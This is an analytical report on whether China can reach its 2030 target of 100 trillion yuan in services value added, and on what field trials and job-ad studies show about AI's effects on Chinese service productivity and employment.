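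| Period | Services value added, trillion yuan | Growth in current prices | Growth in constant prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 76.61 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 80.89 | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| First three quarters of 2026 | 62.83 | 6.0% | 5.2% |

The two growth rates were almost equal in 2024 and 2025, so service prices overall were roughly flat and prices fell mostly in industry and construction. Hong's comparison therefore gives about the right result, even though its method is flawed. On either measure, services have been growing faster than the target requires.

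If the service sector grew 6% a year in current prices, it would pass 100 trillion yuan in 2029. If it grows 6% in 2026 as a whole, it will need only about 3.9% a year after that to get there by 2030. China could still miss the target. If growth averaged 3.5% a year from 2027, for example, the sector would reach only 98.4 trillion yuan.

Prices could make the target much easier or harder to reach. If service prices stay flat, output has to grow 4.3% a year in constant prices. If prices fall 1% a year, output has to grow 5.4%, slightly faster than in 2026. If they rise 1% a year, 3.3% is enough. Consumer prices rose 0.9% in the first three quarters of 2026 and producer prices 2.3%, according to China.org.cn's *GDP Reached 107.1071 Trillion Yuan in the First Three Quarters, Up 4.6%* (2026). Part of that rise came from higher energy prices, which do little to help meet the target. For example,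 a courier company that raises its fees only enough to cover higher fuel costs has more revenue but the same value added.

### Growth in 2026

Services accounted for 66.3% of China's economic growth in the first three quarters of 2026, 5.6 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to the Economic Information Daily. Their share rose mainly because the rest of the economy weakened. Services growth slowed slightly, from 5.4% in the first three quarters of 2025 to 5.2% a year later, while growth in industry and construction together slowed much more, from 4.9% to 3.8%. The 2025 growth rates are from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Third Quarter of 2025*.

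Most of the 66.3% also follows from the sector's size. If services had grown at the same rate as the economy, they would still have provided about 58% of its growth.

Growth within the sector was very uneven. In the first three quarters, leasing and business services grew 12.3%, and information transmission, software and IT services grew 10.4%. These two industries made up less than a fifth of services in the first half but produced more than a third of the sector's growth, according to a rough estimate based on the National Bureau of Statistics' *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter*. Wholesale and retail grew 3.7%, and real estate shrank by 0.2%.

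These two industries could supply much of the growth needed to reach the target. If they made up 17% of services in 2025 and grow by 10% a year in current prices, the rest of the sector would need to grow only about 3% a year. But if the two slowed to retail's growth rate, the sector would probably miss the target.

### What it implies for the structure of the economy

The target is an amount in yuan, so services' share of GDP in 2030 will also depend on how fast the rest of the economy grows. The table starts from 2025 GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan and assumes services reach exactly 100 trillion.

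| Annual GDP growth in current prices | GDP in 2030, trillion yuan | Services' share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 162.5 | 61.5% |
| 4% | 170.6 | 58.6% |
| 5% | 178.9 | 55.9% |
| 5.6% | 184.1 | 54.3% |

If the economy grows 4% a year, services' share of it would have to rise by just under one percentage point in five years to reach the target, less than the 1.4 points it gained between 2023 and 2025. At 5% growth, China could reach the target even if that share fell, because keeping it at its 2025 level of 57.7% would mean services output of about 103 trillion yuan.

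The last row is close to the present pace. In CNFOL's *Deputy Head of the National Bureau of Statistics Answers Questions on the Economy in the First Three Quarters of 2026*, Mao Shengyong, a deputy head of the bureau, said GDP had increased by 5.7 trillion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, which works out at about 5.6%. Producer prices were 5.0% higher in September than a year earlier, and continued rises would probably increase industry's share of GDP even if factories produced no more goods.

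The target therefore does not require China's economy to rely more on services, or to have a particular mix of them. Huanqiu's report projects that consumer services will provide 8 to 9 trillion yuan of the increase, assuming they keep roughly their present share of the sector. But China could also reach the target mostly through software, finance and consulting for businesses, with little improvement in elderly care. A target for services' share of GDP, or for household spending on services, would have been a better test of the rebalancing that many economists want.

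### Local targets

Some local governments are aiming for faster growth than the State Council is. Jiangsu, a rich coastal province north of Shanghai, wants about 10 trillion yuan of value added from services by 2030, up from 7.69 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's Korean-language report *China Turns Services into a "Future Engine"* (2026). That requires growth of about 5.4% a year. If services grew at that rate nationwide, they would reach 105 trillion yuan.

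Chongqing's target of 2.2 trillion yuan by 2027 requires its services to grow about 5.3% a year. That is slower than from 2021 to 2025, when they grew about 7.7% a year in current prices and, according to the city's statistics bureau, 6.7% a year in constant prices.

Guangdong is aiming for more than 11 trillion yuan by 2030 and Shanghai for about 6 trillion. The targets for Guangdong, Shanghai and Jiangsu add up to 27 trillion yuan, more than a quarter of the national target. Jing'an district, in central Shanghai, is aiming for about 450 billion yuan by 2030, or 7.5% of the city's target.

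These ambitions make the national target look modest, but local plans are weak evidence of what will happen. Local governments also compete for the same companies. Chongqing wants firms to set up regional headquarters, research offices and payment settlement offices there. If a company moves its settlement office from Chengdu to Chongqing, Chongqing gets closer to its target without adding to the national total.

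### Revisions and growth on paper

Statistical revisions could also bring China closer to the target. After an economic census, the National Bureau of Statistics (2024) raised its estimate of services value added in 2023 from 68.82 to 72.92 trillion yuan. This revision of 4.09 trillion yuan equals about a fifth of the increase that the target requires. The 2024 figure is 11.3% higher than the old 2023 figure, and the revision accounts for more than half of the difference.

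The bureau had good reasons for the revision. Censuses find small businesses that regular surveys miss, and many of these are in services. The bureau also changed how it values urban housing. GDP includes an estimate of the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves, and the new method added 1.34 trillion yuan to GDP without any extra building, sales or rentals.

China usually holds an economic census every five years, so the next one should cover 2028, and its results should be out before officials announce the 2030 figure. If that census raised the measured size of the service sector by the same percentage as the last one did, the sector would need to grow only about 3.1% a year, apart from the revision, to reach the target. An independent assessment should therefore compare the 2030 figure with a 2025 figure revised on the same basis.

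Routine revisions are much smaller. The final figure for 2024 GDP was 101.8 billion yuan below the first estimate, a cut of less than 0.1%, and the services figure was revised up slightly, according to Jiemian's *China trims 2024 GDP level after final revision, growth unchanged at 5.0%*. The bureau publishes its first annual estimate around 20 January, before it has most firms' annual accounts, and describes such estimates as "based largely on estimation" (National Bureau of Statistics, 2025). This timing could matter if the result is close, because officials could announce success in January 2031, while the final figure might not come out until January 2032.

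Companies can also move output into services by reorganising. The bureau assigns each legal entity to an industry according to its main activity. A carmaker's design department normally counts as manufacturing, but if the carmaker turns it into a separate company, the same designers count as services. The State Council calls for specialised producer services in the hope that such companies will become more efficient or find outside customers, but the services total rises as soon as the department becomes a separate company, whether or not that happens.

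Local officials have reasons to favour such changes. Chongqing plans regular "horse races" that compare how well its districts and counties develop services. A district official who needs a better result this year may find it easier to persuade a factory to split off its warehouse than to attract a good hospital. Officials may also be tempted to exaggerate their figures. The bureau has some protection because it uses tax and bank records as well as surveys, and checks its results against other data. The modest national target also gives officials less reason to invent growth, because ordinary growth is enough to meet it.

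### AI and the target

Reaching 100 trillion yuan would be almost no evidence of AI's effect on services. The sector grew faster than the required rate before AI was in wide use. It grew 5.1% in 2024, when only 20.2% of larger service firms used AI, according to China Information News. China could reach the target if services kept growing in this way, or if they grew more slowly with some inflation.

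AI could even make the target harder to reach. Suppose a translation agency charges 1,000 yuan per document and translates 100 documents a month. With AI, it cuts its price to 400 yuan and translates 200. Its output doubles, but its monthly revenue falls from 100,000 yuan to 80,000, and its value added probably falls too. If its customers export machinery, some of the benefit appears as higher value added in manufacturing, which does not count towards the target. AI would more clearly help China reach the target where lower prices bring in many more customers, or where firms use it to offer services that people could not buy before.

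## What AI has done for output in Chinese services

Whether AI makes Chinese services more productive is a separate question from whether the sector reaches 100 trillion yuan. In trials at Chinese companies and hospitals, AI sped up particular tasks but usually had a much smaller effect on the whole job. None of the trials measured value added.

### Why productivity in services grows slowly

The American economist William Baumol explained the problem, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. Suppose a factory worker makes 10 kettles a day, a carer looks after 10 residents, and each earns 300 yuan a day. Labour costs 30 yuan per kettle and 30 yuan per resident. Over ten years, better machines let the factory worker make 20 kettles a day, so the factory can pay 600 yuan a day without spending more on labour per kettle. The care home has to offer similar pay or lose its staff, but each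 carer still looks after 10 residents, so labour now costs 60 yuan per resident.

The disease also slows growth in the whole economy as more people work in services. If half the workers make kettles and half provide care, total output at the original prices rises 50% in ten years, or about 4.1% a year. If only a fifth make kettles, it rises 20%, or 1.8% a year.

AI can raise a service worker's output by doing part of the work. If a carer spends two hours of an eight-hour shift on records and AI halves that time, the carer has seven hours for residents instead of six and can look after almost 17% more of them. AI can also let one worker serve more people at once, for example when a nurse responds to alerts from thirty homes. The work that AI can't do limits the gain, so even if AI took over all the carer's records, the carer could look after at most a third more residents.

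Value added can leave out much of what patients, old people and pupils gain from AI. Statisticians usually value a free public service by what it costs to provide, which is mainly wages. If teachers at a state school use AI to explain fractions better, or a clinic uses it to diagnose more accurately for the same fee, value added stays the same. If AI cuts the wage bill of a public nursing home, the home's value added can even fall.

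Some harm may also be missing from the statistics. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a June 2026 study of secondary pupils in one county in central China. Such a loss of learning would not lower the schools' value added.

### Customer service and online retail

The best evidence from China comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. In early 2024 Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 new customer service agents to receive an AI tool that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 2.56 million chats. Agents with the tool identified the problem 8.2% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter, which saved under six seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers came back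 with the same problem just as often.

Agents often have to wait for a seller or another system to approve a solution, and the tool could not shorten that wait. They also used its suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the tool in every chat would have shortened them by 4.2%.

The tool helped weak agents most. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest past ratings, it shortened chats by 5.9% and raised ratings by 0.81 points. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more customers came back. Top agents who used it spent longer in other customers' chats and answered more slowly, so it may have disrupted a routine that already worked. Unusually high or low ratings also tend to move back towards the average, but comparing these agents with similar ones in the control group should remove that effect.

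Later in 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent that conducted whole chats while a worker supervised. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 randomly assigned workers and 680,676 chats from August of that year. The AI could take only standard cases, 5.8% of the total. Those chats were 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points. Across all chats, average length fell by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

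More than half of that saving seems to have come from chats that did not involve the AI. Workers finished these chats 1.8% faster and earned slightly better ratings, apparently because fewer routine cases distracted them.

The AI finished 35% of its cases alone. These chats were 64.6% shorter than comparable human ones, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but they gave much lower ratings. When a worker had to take over, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start, by 19.1% if the problem was beyond the AI's abilities and by 40.8% if the monitoring software had detected a frustrated customer. The gain from such an agent depends heavily on how often it can finish a case alone.

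Chat length is a poor measure of labour because Taobao workers handle about three chats at once. Ending one chat 15 seconds sooner may save only five seconds of work, while having AI conduct a chat alone may save nearly all the work that chat would have required. Alibaba employees co-wrote both papers, but random assignment makes the main results hard to dismiss.

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, measured how generative AI affected sales in seven randomised experiments in 2023 and 2024 on an unnamed platform that sells to more than 100 countries and regions. The effects ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% rise. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, where customers previously had no live help. Better search and product descriptions typically raised sales by 2–3%.

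Fang and colleagues estimate the combined gain at about $5 per consumer a year. Some of this may be spending that would otherwise have gone to rivals, in which case retail as a whole gained less. The findings probably apply best to Chinese platforms that export, since they also have to serve customers in many languages and so need AI translation more than a shop in Chongqing does.

### Hospitals

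A trial at two hospitals in western China found a larger time saving. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly divided 2,069 patients into three groups. Two groups talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, one of them with help from staff. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own than for those who did not use it (3.14 minutes compared with 4.41). Patients who used the chatbot also found communicating with the doctor easier and were more satisfied.

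Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each chatbot report, compared with a few seconds on a usual report. Including this time, the chatbot reduced a doctor's work per patient by about 24%, enough in principle to see 32% more patients. Doctors in the trial actually saw 15.3% more patients per shift than similar doctors outside it. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers matched the two groups by specialty, shift and rank instead of assigning doctors at random. At least a third of the trial doctors' patients had not used the chatbot, which limited the possible gain.

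Part of the work moved to patients, who spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Consultations became shorter, but patients spent more time giving information overall. This is worthwhile if doctors are scarce, as they often are in poorer regions. The main risk is that doctors may miss something in a shorter consultation. Tao and colleagues found no systematic change in doctors' notes, but they did not test whether patients recovered better or sooner.

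The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, so other Chinese hospitals would probably need to adapt a Chinese model and check that it works equally well. More than a third of the participants had monthly incomes below 2,000 yuan, so the result is not limited to rich urban patients.

### Logistics and evidence across firms

The evidence from logistics is weaker. *Learning to Estimate Package Delivery Time* (2025) describes an AI model that JD Logistics, a large delivery company, used at more than 70 stations in Beijing. The model predicts when each parcel will arrive, so managers can reassign pickups from couriers who are running late. After JD Logistics introduced the model, these stations had an on-time rate 0.68% higher than about 300 others. The company did not choose the stations at random, so better managers or easier routes could explain some of the difference.

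Delivery robots are more visible but have made little difference so far. *Human or Robot?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers 32 campus stations of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, from January to November 2024. Robots made 57% of the deliveries, but most users collected their own parcels, so robots delivered only about 1.8% of all parcels that arrived. The study is about which service people choose and does not measure parcels per worker.

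Jian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The sustainability payoff of AI*, found that listed Chinese companies that used AI more intensively between 2011 and 2023 had higher total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. They compared changes across firms over time, but firms that adopt AI may also have better managers or newer equipment, which could explain some of the difference. Most of the period came before today's large language models, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of the AI agents that the State Council now wants firms to buy.

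### Coding tools

The guidelines single out programming tools. The largest recent studies of these tools come from outside China, and the main Chinese trial is older. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied programmers at Ant Group, the payments company, after it introduced a coding assistant called CodeFuse in September 2023. According to slides by Gambacorta, 335 programmers had the tool and 884 did not. Finextra's *BIS field study show AI use can boost productivity among programmers* reported that those with the tool wrote 55% more lines of code, with a clear gain mainly among junior staff. Senior programmers used it less often. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, because good programmers often solve a problem by deleting code.

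*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical request became larger.

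AI accounts for only part of that increase. Comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave an average gain after adoption of only about 14–18%, with weak statistical support. The researchers argue that these methods understate the effect because it grows with practice. The gain was small at first, and developers took about nine months to double their output.

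The extra code doubled each reviewer's load, and the share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as AI took over much of the checking. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, so there was no obvious collapse in quality. However, some faults take longer to appear, especially security holes and code that later developers cannot understand.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI coding tools affected both the amount of code written and the software released and used. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, an international code-sharing site, with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought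 it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose only 50%, and releases of finished software 30%. More new apps appeared in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

People still have to decide what to build, review it, release it and find users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. An elasticity this low means that extra code is a poor substitute for review. If the two matter equally, a simplified version of their model is

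output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3).

With review fixed at 1, tripling the amount of code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by no more than 26%. The remedy is to speed up review too, as the company in the other study did by giving much of it to AI.

| Study | Task AI helped with | Effect on the task | Wider result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues, Taobao | Identifying a problem | 8.2% less time | Whole chat 1.1% shorter |
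| Wang and colleagues, Taobao | Standard chats | 16.8% less time | All chats 3.2% shorter |
| Tao and colleagues, two Chinese hospitals | Consultations | 28.7% less time | 15.3% more patients per shift |
| Demirer and colleagues, GitHub | Saving code changes | 180% more | 30% more releases |

The problem of review almost certainly applies in China too, because Chinese software also needs testing, approval and customers. The gain may differ in size, however. The company with 802 developers is anonymous, but its staff used Claude Code, which Anthropic does not offer in mainland China, so it is probably elsewhere. It also set no limit on AI use, and its spending on Claude Code reached $856 (roughly 5,800 yuan) per developer in April 2026. Cheaper Chinese models would lower that bill, but a shortage of computing power could limit heavy use.

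Old software is another obstacle. At the same company, AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Many banks and hospitals depend on old systems, so their programmers may gain less than those at new software companies.

### Adoption surveys, usage and company reports

Surveys cover far more firms and people than the trials, but they can't show what output would have been without AI. The 20.2% figure for larger service firms dates from 2024, and public use has grown quickly since. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) counted 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from 17.6% a year earlier. Many of them may use AI for entertainment or personal questions, which doesn't raise service firms' output.

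Estimates of how many industrial firms use AI differ. The research firm IDC estimated that 47.5% used AI or agents in 2025, up from 9.6% in 2024, but the newsletter China Innovation Watch questions this estimate. The NDRC cited the 47.5% figure in August 2025, before the year had ended. Caixin Global's *China accelerates AI push as industry surpasses 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) gave a rate of just over 30% for large manufacturers. Large firms usually adopt AI sooner than small ones, so their lower rate probably comes from different definitions or samples.

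*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives in the United States and found that AI had raised output per worker, by amounts that varied by sector. The results rely on the opinions of executives, who can see costs and sales that outsiders can't, but those who have just paid for AI also have reason to believe that it works. Their answers are only indirect evidence about China, where wages and software prices differ.

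Token counts are a timelier measure of AI use. China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, or about 100,000 per person, according to TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026). That was over 40% more than at the end of 2025. But higher token use doesn't necessarily mean more output, since an agent that fails after a long attempt uses more tokens than one that quickly gives the right answer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

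Official growth figures don't show AI's effect separately either. Part of the rapid growth in software and IT services may come from selling AI to other firms, whether or not those firms become more productive. At a July press conference, National Bureau of Statistics officials linked the growth of professional services to demand from manufacturers that are upgrading, but did not estimate AI's share.

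Company reports are useful mainly for showing what is possible. JD Logistics estimated that using its delivery model nationwide could prevent about 136,000 late parcels a day and save more than 270,000 yuan a day, or about 1.35 yuan for each of 200,000 couriers. The estimate assumes that other stations would do as well as those in Beijing.

The cross-border retailer went from a few AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025. Its managers presumably thought the early ones were worth the cost, though fear of falling behind rivals could also explain the increase. The retailer may not be typical, since failed projects rarely become public case studies.

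### How China could measure the 70% and 90% targets

If the AI Plus targets refer to people, the 70% target for 2027 is achievable. Generative AI use rose by 25.2 percentage points in 2025, and another year at that pace would bring it to 68% by the end of 2026. The 90% target for 2030 would be much harder to meet, because only 80.1% of the population used the internet at the end of 2025.

Measuring AI use by the share of firms would give a different answer from measuring it by the share of workers they employ. If ten large companies with 1,000 employees each use AI and ninety small ones with ten employees each do not, only 10% of the companies use AI, but they employ 92% of the workers. Officials could truthfully report either figure.

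Even within one company, measured AI use depends on whether one counts companies, workers or chats. In Alibaba's first trial, about 82% of the agents with access used the tool at least once, and they used it in 21.5% of chats. A survey of companies would record that Alibaba had adopted AI, but the share of chats is the measure most closely related to output.

China could adapt the representative survey of businesses that the U.S. Census Bureau carries out every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. A similar survey of all Chinese firms would probably start far below 70%, because it would include huge numbers of small shops and restaurants. Repeating the same questions would at least show how fast use was growing.

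China Daily reported in August 2026 that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under MIIT, had led the drafting of supply-side standards, which define the AI sector and AI companies. Standards for what counts as using AI would be more helpful for the adoption targets. They should measure how many hours of work involve AI and for which tasks, separately for each service industry, and count AI agents separately from devices.

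Even high adoption would not imply higher output. A hotel might use AI to write advertisements that bring in no guests, or to answer questions that its website already answered. The trials show that the effect on output depends on what share of the work AI can finish, what customers think of the result, and whether the next stage of the work can keep up, none of which an adoption rate measures.

### Reasons for optimism and doubt

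Early trials may understate what AI will eventually do, because models improve and companies need time to reorganise work around a new technology. The Taobao trials tested AI from 2024, which is old by the standards of late 2026. The agent in the second trial could take on fewer than one chat in ten, but it saved a great deal of time on those it finished alone. If better models can finish half of all chats and save as much time on each, the average chat would be about 32% shorter. The GitHub study supports this hope, since each new generation of tools added to the gain.

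A sceptic can answer that AI has improved final results much less than it has improved individual tasks. Taobao's customers came back with the same problems just as often, and new apps attracted no more downloads or ratings in total than before. The chats that AI does not yet handle are also harder than those it does. Most of the Chinese business evidence comes from a few technology companies with excellent data and their own engineers, which small hotels and freight companies lack. Services as a whole are also growing at about the same pace as in 2024, when few service firms used AI.

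That last comparison is weak evidence, because a gain from AI could have offset weakness elsewhere, such as in property. AI appears to have made a real difference in software and in some well-organised customer service and hospital work, but there is no good evidence yet of a large effect on Chinese services as a whole. The optimist's case about future models is plausible, but testing it will require newer trials in ordinary firms.

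Local governments could run such a trial cheaply. When more small firms apply for AI vouchers than a city can afford to support, the city could award the vouchers by lottery and follow both the winners and the losers for two years. Clinics, freight companies, hotels and accountancy firms would each need a separate comparison. Researchers should measure value added per hour worked, adjusted for price changes, as well as the number of customers served and the quality of service. For clinics, measuring quality means checking missed diagnoses as well as patient satisfaction.

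If the optimists are right, firms that win vouchers in the lottery will produce more per hour than firms that lose, with no fall in quality, and the gap will widen in the second year as staff learn to use AI. If the sceptics are right, the winners will use far more tokens and finish some tasks faster, but their value added per hour and number of customers will be about the same as the losers'.

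## Whether AI will add or remove service jobs

Services employ about 360 million people in China, nearly half of all workers, as Wang Jing of China National Radio wrote in *Where Will 20 Trillion Yuan of Growth in Services Come From?* (2026). If AI lets each service worker do more, China could produce the same services with fewer people. The guidelines are meant to increase employment, but they also promote coding tools and AI agents, which firms buy largely to do work that people would otherwise do.

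In June 2026 the State Council issued a second plan, the *15th Five-Year Plan for the Employment-First Strategy*, which calls for services to absorb more workers and sets avoiding mass unemployment as the minimum goal. This sharpens the conflict because officials need the service sector to use much more AI and still hire.

### Why officials expect more jobs

Wang Jing expects growth in services to create many good jobs, especially in elderly care, childcare and community services, where people can work close to home while looking after their own families. The new occupations include health carers, elderly care specialists and assessors who judge how much help an old person needs.

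The strongest part of the official case is rising demand for services. As incomes rise, families tend to spend more on health care, education and entertainment, which need a lot of labour, according to Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University in *How Does Progress in AI Affect Inequality?* (2026), a review of research on AI and work. AI can take over a carer's record-keeping but not the care itself, so a care home that doubles its number of residents still needs many more carers.

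The State Council's target is in yuan, not jobs. A software company can add a billion yuan of output with far fewer people than a chain of nurseries would need, so the number of jobs depends on which services grow.

Officials also point to new kinds of work. China added 72 occupations to its official classification in the past five years, including AI trainer, and announced another 11 in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). The labour ministry plans to write or revise more than 200 occupational standards by 2030. Listing an occupation helps colleges design courses and employers compare candidates, but it doesn't create jobs. Xinhua also reports that new AI job postings on the recruitment platform Maimai rose 789% in the first seven months of 2026. However, a rise from 1,000 postings to 8,900 would give the same percentage and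 would hardly matter to 360 million workers.

Qiu Chaoyi (2026), in a commentary published on Huanqiu, notes that China added more than 12 million urban jobs a year during five years of rapid technological change. It added another 10.52 million in the first nine months of 2026. This official count subtracts people who retire or die but not people who lose their jobs, so it can stay high even while many workers are replaced. Qiu accepts that AI may take over some standardised and entry-level jobs.

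### The jobs at risk

Programmers, customer service agents and office clerks work mostly with text on a screen, which is what language models handle best. Couriers and drivers are less exposed to language models, but robots and driverless vehicles could still take over their work. So far delivery robots have replaced little of it, as the study of Cainiao's campus stations showed.

Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warns in *Guiding AI to Create More and Better Jobs* (2025) that the new jobs may be fewer than the lost ones and may come later. For example, a call-centre worker who loses a job in 2027 would have to wait three years to work in a care home that opens in 2030, and the home may be in another city. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai recommends reforming welfare and household registration, which would make such a move easier.

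Pay is another obstacle, because care work generally pays much less than programming. A programmer with a mortgage will probably look for another office job first, and may wait a long time for one. Care homes could attract programmers by paying more, but they would then have to charge families more or get more public money. Lower-paid clerks and couriers have less to lose by switching, although some will dislike care work or be bad at it.

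The economist Zhang Jie of Renmin University is more hopeful, but agrees that the speed of the change matters. Zhang told Beijing Daily (2026) that the internet was mainly used to connect people, whereas AI is mainly used to replace their work. If the change is gradual, workers can move between industries and learn new skills, and Zhang expects tourism, culture and modern services to create many of the jobs they need.

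### How output and productivity determine employment

Employment grows when output grows faster than output per worker. If output grows at rate g and output per worker at rate p, employment grows at (1 + g) / (1 + p) − 1, which is close to g − p when both rates are small.

| Annual growth in output | Jobs if output per worker grows 3% | Jobs if it grows 4.5% | Jobs if it grows 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
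| 4.3% | +1.3% | −0.2% | −1.6% |
| 5.2% | +2.1% | +0.7% | −0.8% |
| 7% | +3.9% | +2.4% | +0.9% |

The first row is the growth rate needed to reach the 100 trillion yuan target if prices stay flat. At that rate, service employment would rise from 360 million to about 383 million in five years if productivity grew 3% a year, or fall to about 332 million if it grew 6%. The second row is the growth rate in the first three quarters of 2026.

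Output per worker in Chinese services rose by nearly 6% a year from 2021 to 2025, before most firms used AI. The National Bureau of Statistics counted about 358 million service workers in 2020, almost as many as now, while output grew by an average of 5.8% a year over the next five years. Part of that growth was recovery from the pandemic. If productivity kept rising at that pace and output grew only as fast as the target requires, services would lose more than 1% of their workers each year, even if AI added nothing to the trend. The official case therefore depends on demand for services growing faster than productivity.

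AI can raise demand by making services cheaper. Suppose a bookkeeping firm has ten employees and 200 clients, and AI lets each employee handle 30 clients instead of 20. The firm now needs 300 clients to keep everyone busy. If lower fees bring its total to 360, it has to hire two more people, but if they bring it to only 240, it needs eight employees.

*Artificial Intelligence Application and Enterprise Employment* (2024), a study of listed Chinese companies, found that companies that used AI more also employed more people, but only where customers responded strongly to lower prices and the AI was capable and suited the company's work. Companies in the same industry that did not use AI lost staff. Some of the AI users' job gains therefore came from rivals, and total employment in the industry grew by less than those gains.

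Total service employment can also rise while some occupations lose many jobs. Suppose 30 of every 100 service workers are in office jobs that shrink by 4% a year, and the other 70 are in jobs that grow by 3%. Total employment rises by 0.9% in the first year. Officials could correctly report that services were adding jobs while millions of clerks were looking for work.

### Job advertisements and pay

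The largest source of Chinese evidence is job ads. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 752.6 million ads from five recruitment platforms, covering January 2022 to June 2026. They used AI to reduce the text to 44,479 distinct tasks, such as maintaining client relationships, and scored each task by how far a language model could speed it up or take it over. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of its task scores.

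The more exposed an occupation was to AI, the more its share of job ads fell. The slope of this relationship was −1.33 for occupations and −0.83 for broad categories of tasks, because many tasks also appear in less exposed jobs. For example, an office manager may keep the books after a firm stops advertising for a bookkeeper. Within the occupations that employers still advertised, the mix of tasks hardly changed.

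On the three platforms with the most consistent coverage, the average exposure of advertised work to AI fell slightly between late 2023 and April 2026, by about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 3% of its starting level. Scores for on-site work and manual skill each rose by about 0.05. Employers were advertising relatively more hands-on work, as one would expect if AI were replacing office jobs.

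Chen and colleagues say the pattern fits the business cycle as well as it fits AI. A weak economy can also make firms cut office hiring first. An occupation's share of ads can fall even when its number of ads does not. If accountancy ads stay at 100 while all ads increase from 1,000 to 1,250, accountancy's share drops from 10% to 8%. Ads also overstate jobs with high turnover, because a restaurant that keeps losing waiters has to keep advertising. This research is a useful early warning, but it does not show that AI has reduced employment.

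Li and Wang describe a 2026 study by Hu Lianyi and colleagues that combined job ads with patents to separate work that AI replaces from work that it assists or creates. Hu and colleagues estimated that AI added a net 1.137 million advertised jobs between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6% of the new jobs on the platform they studied, but most of the AI in those years could not draft a contract or write a program. *AI and jobs* (2025), an international review, reports that Ji and colleagues found a shift in Chinese vacancies between September 2021 and August 2023 towards jobs that need skills complementary to ChatGPT, such as creativity and problem solving.

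The clearest evidence of harm concerns freelance work. Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan studied more than five million online ads for part-time work from July 2022 to June 2023, comparing occupations with different levels of exposure to generative AI. Li and Wang report that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, daily pay fell by about 19.9% on average in highly exposed work such as translation, writing, design and programming. Zhang and Jiang attribute the fall to weaker demand from employers, not to more people offering their services. But they had only about seven months of data after the release, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Such a large early effect calls for some caution, although customers could have used ChatGPT indirectly or begun to expect lower prices.

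AI may also change the kind of contract firms offer. Liu Xing and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in a firm's AI exposure raised flexible workers' share of its labour demand by 1.13 percentage points. When tasks are simpler and more standard, firms can use AI and cheaper temporary staff to replace some full-time employees with little education or experience. A count of jobs would miss this loss of security, because it would still show one job after a temporary clerk replaced a full-time one.

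Some workers have gained from AI. Mo Yiqing and colleagues found that AI skills carried a wage premium of about 8% in job ads from 2014 to 2024. Li Lixing and Mo found that women's pay relative to men's was about 12% higher for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's AI exposure. Women can benefit from this only if employers keep hiring in the exposed occupations.

### Young people

China most needs better evidence about entry-level jobs. Trainee accountants learn their profession by checking invoices, and junior lawyers learn theirs by summarising documents. If AI does these tasks, a firm may save money now but have too few experienced staff in ten years. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, since it can hope to hire people its rivals have trained.

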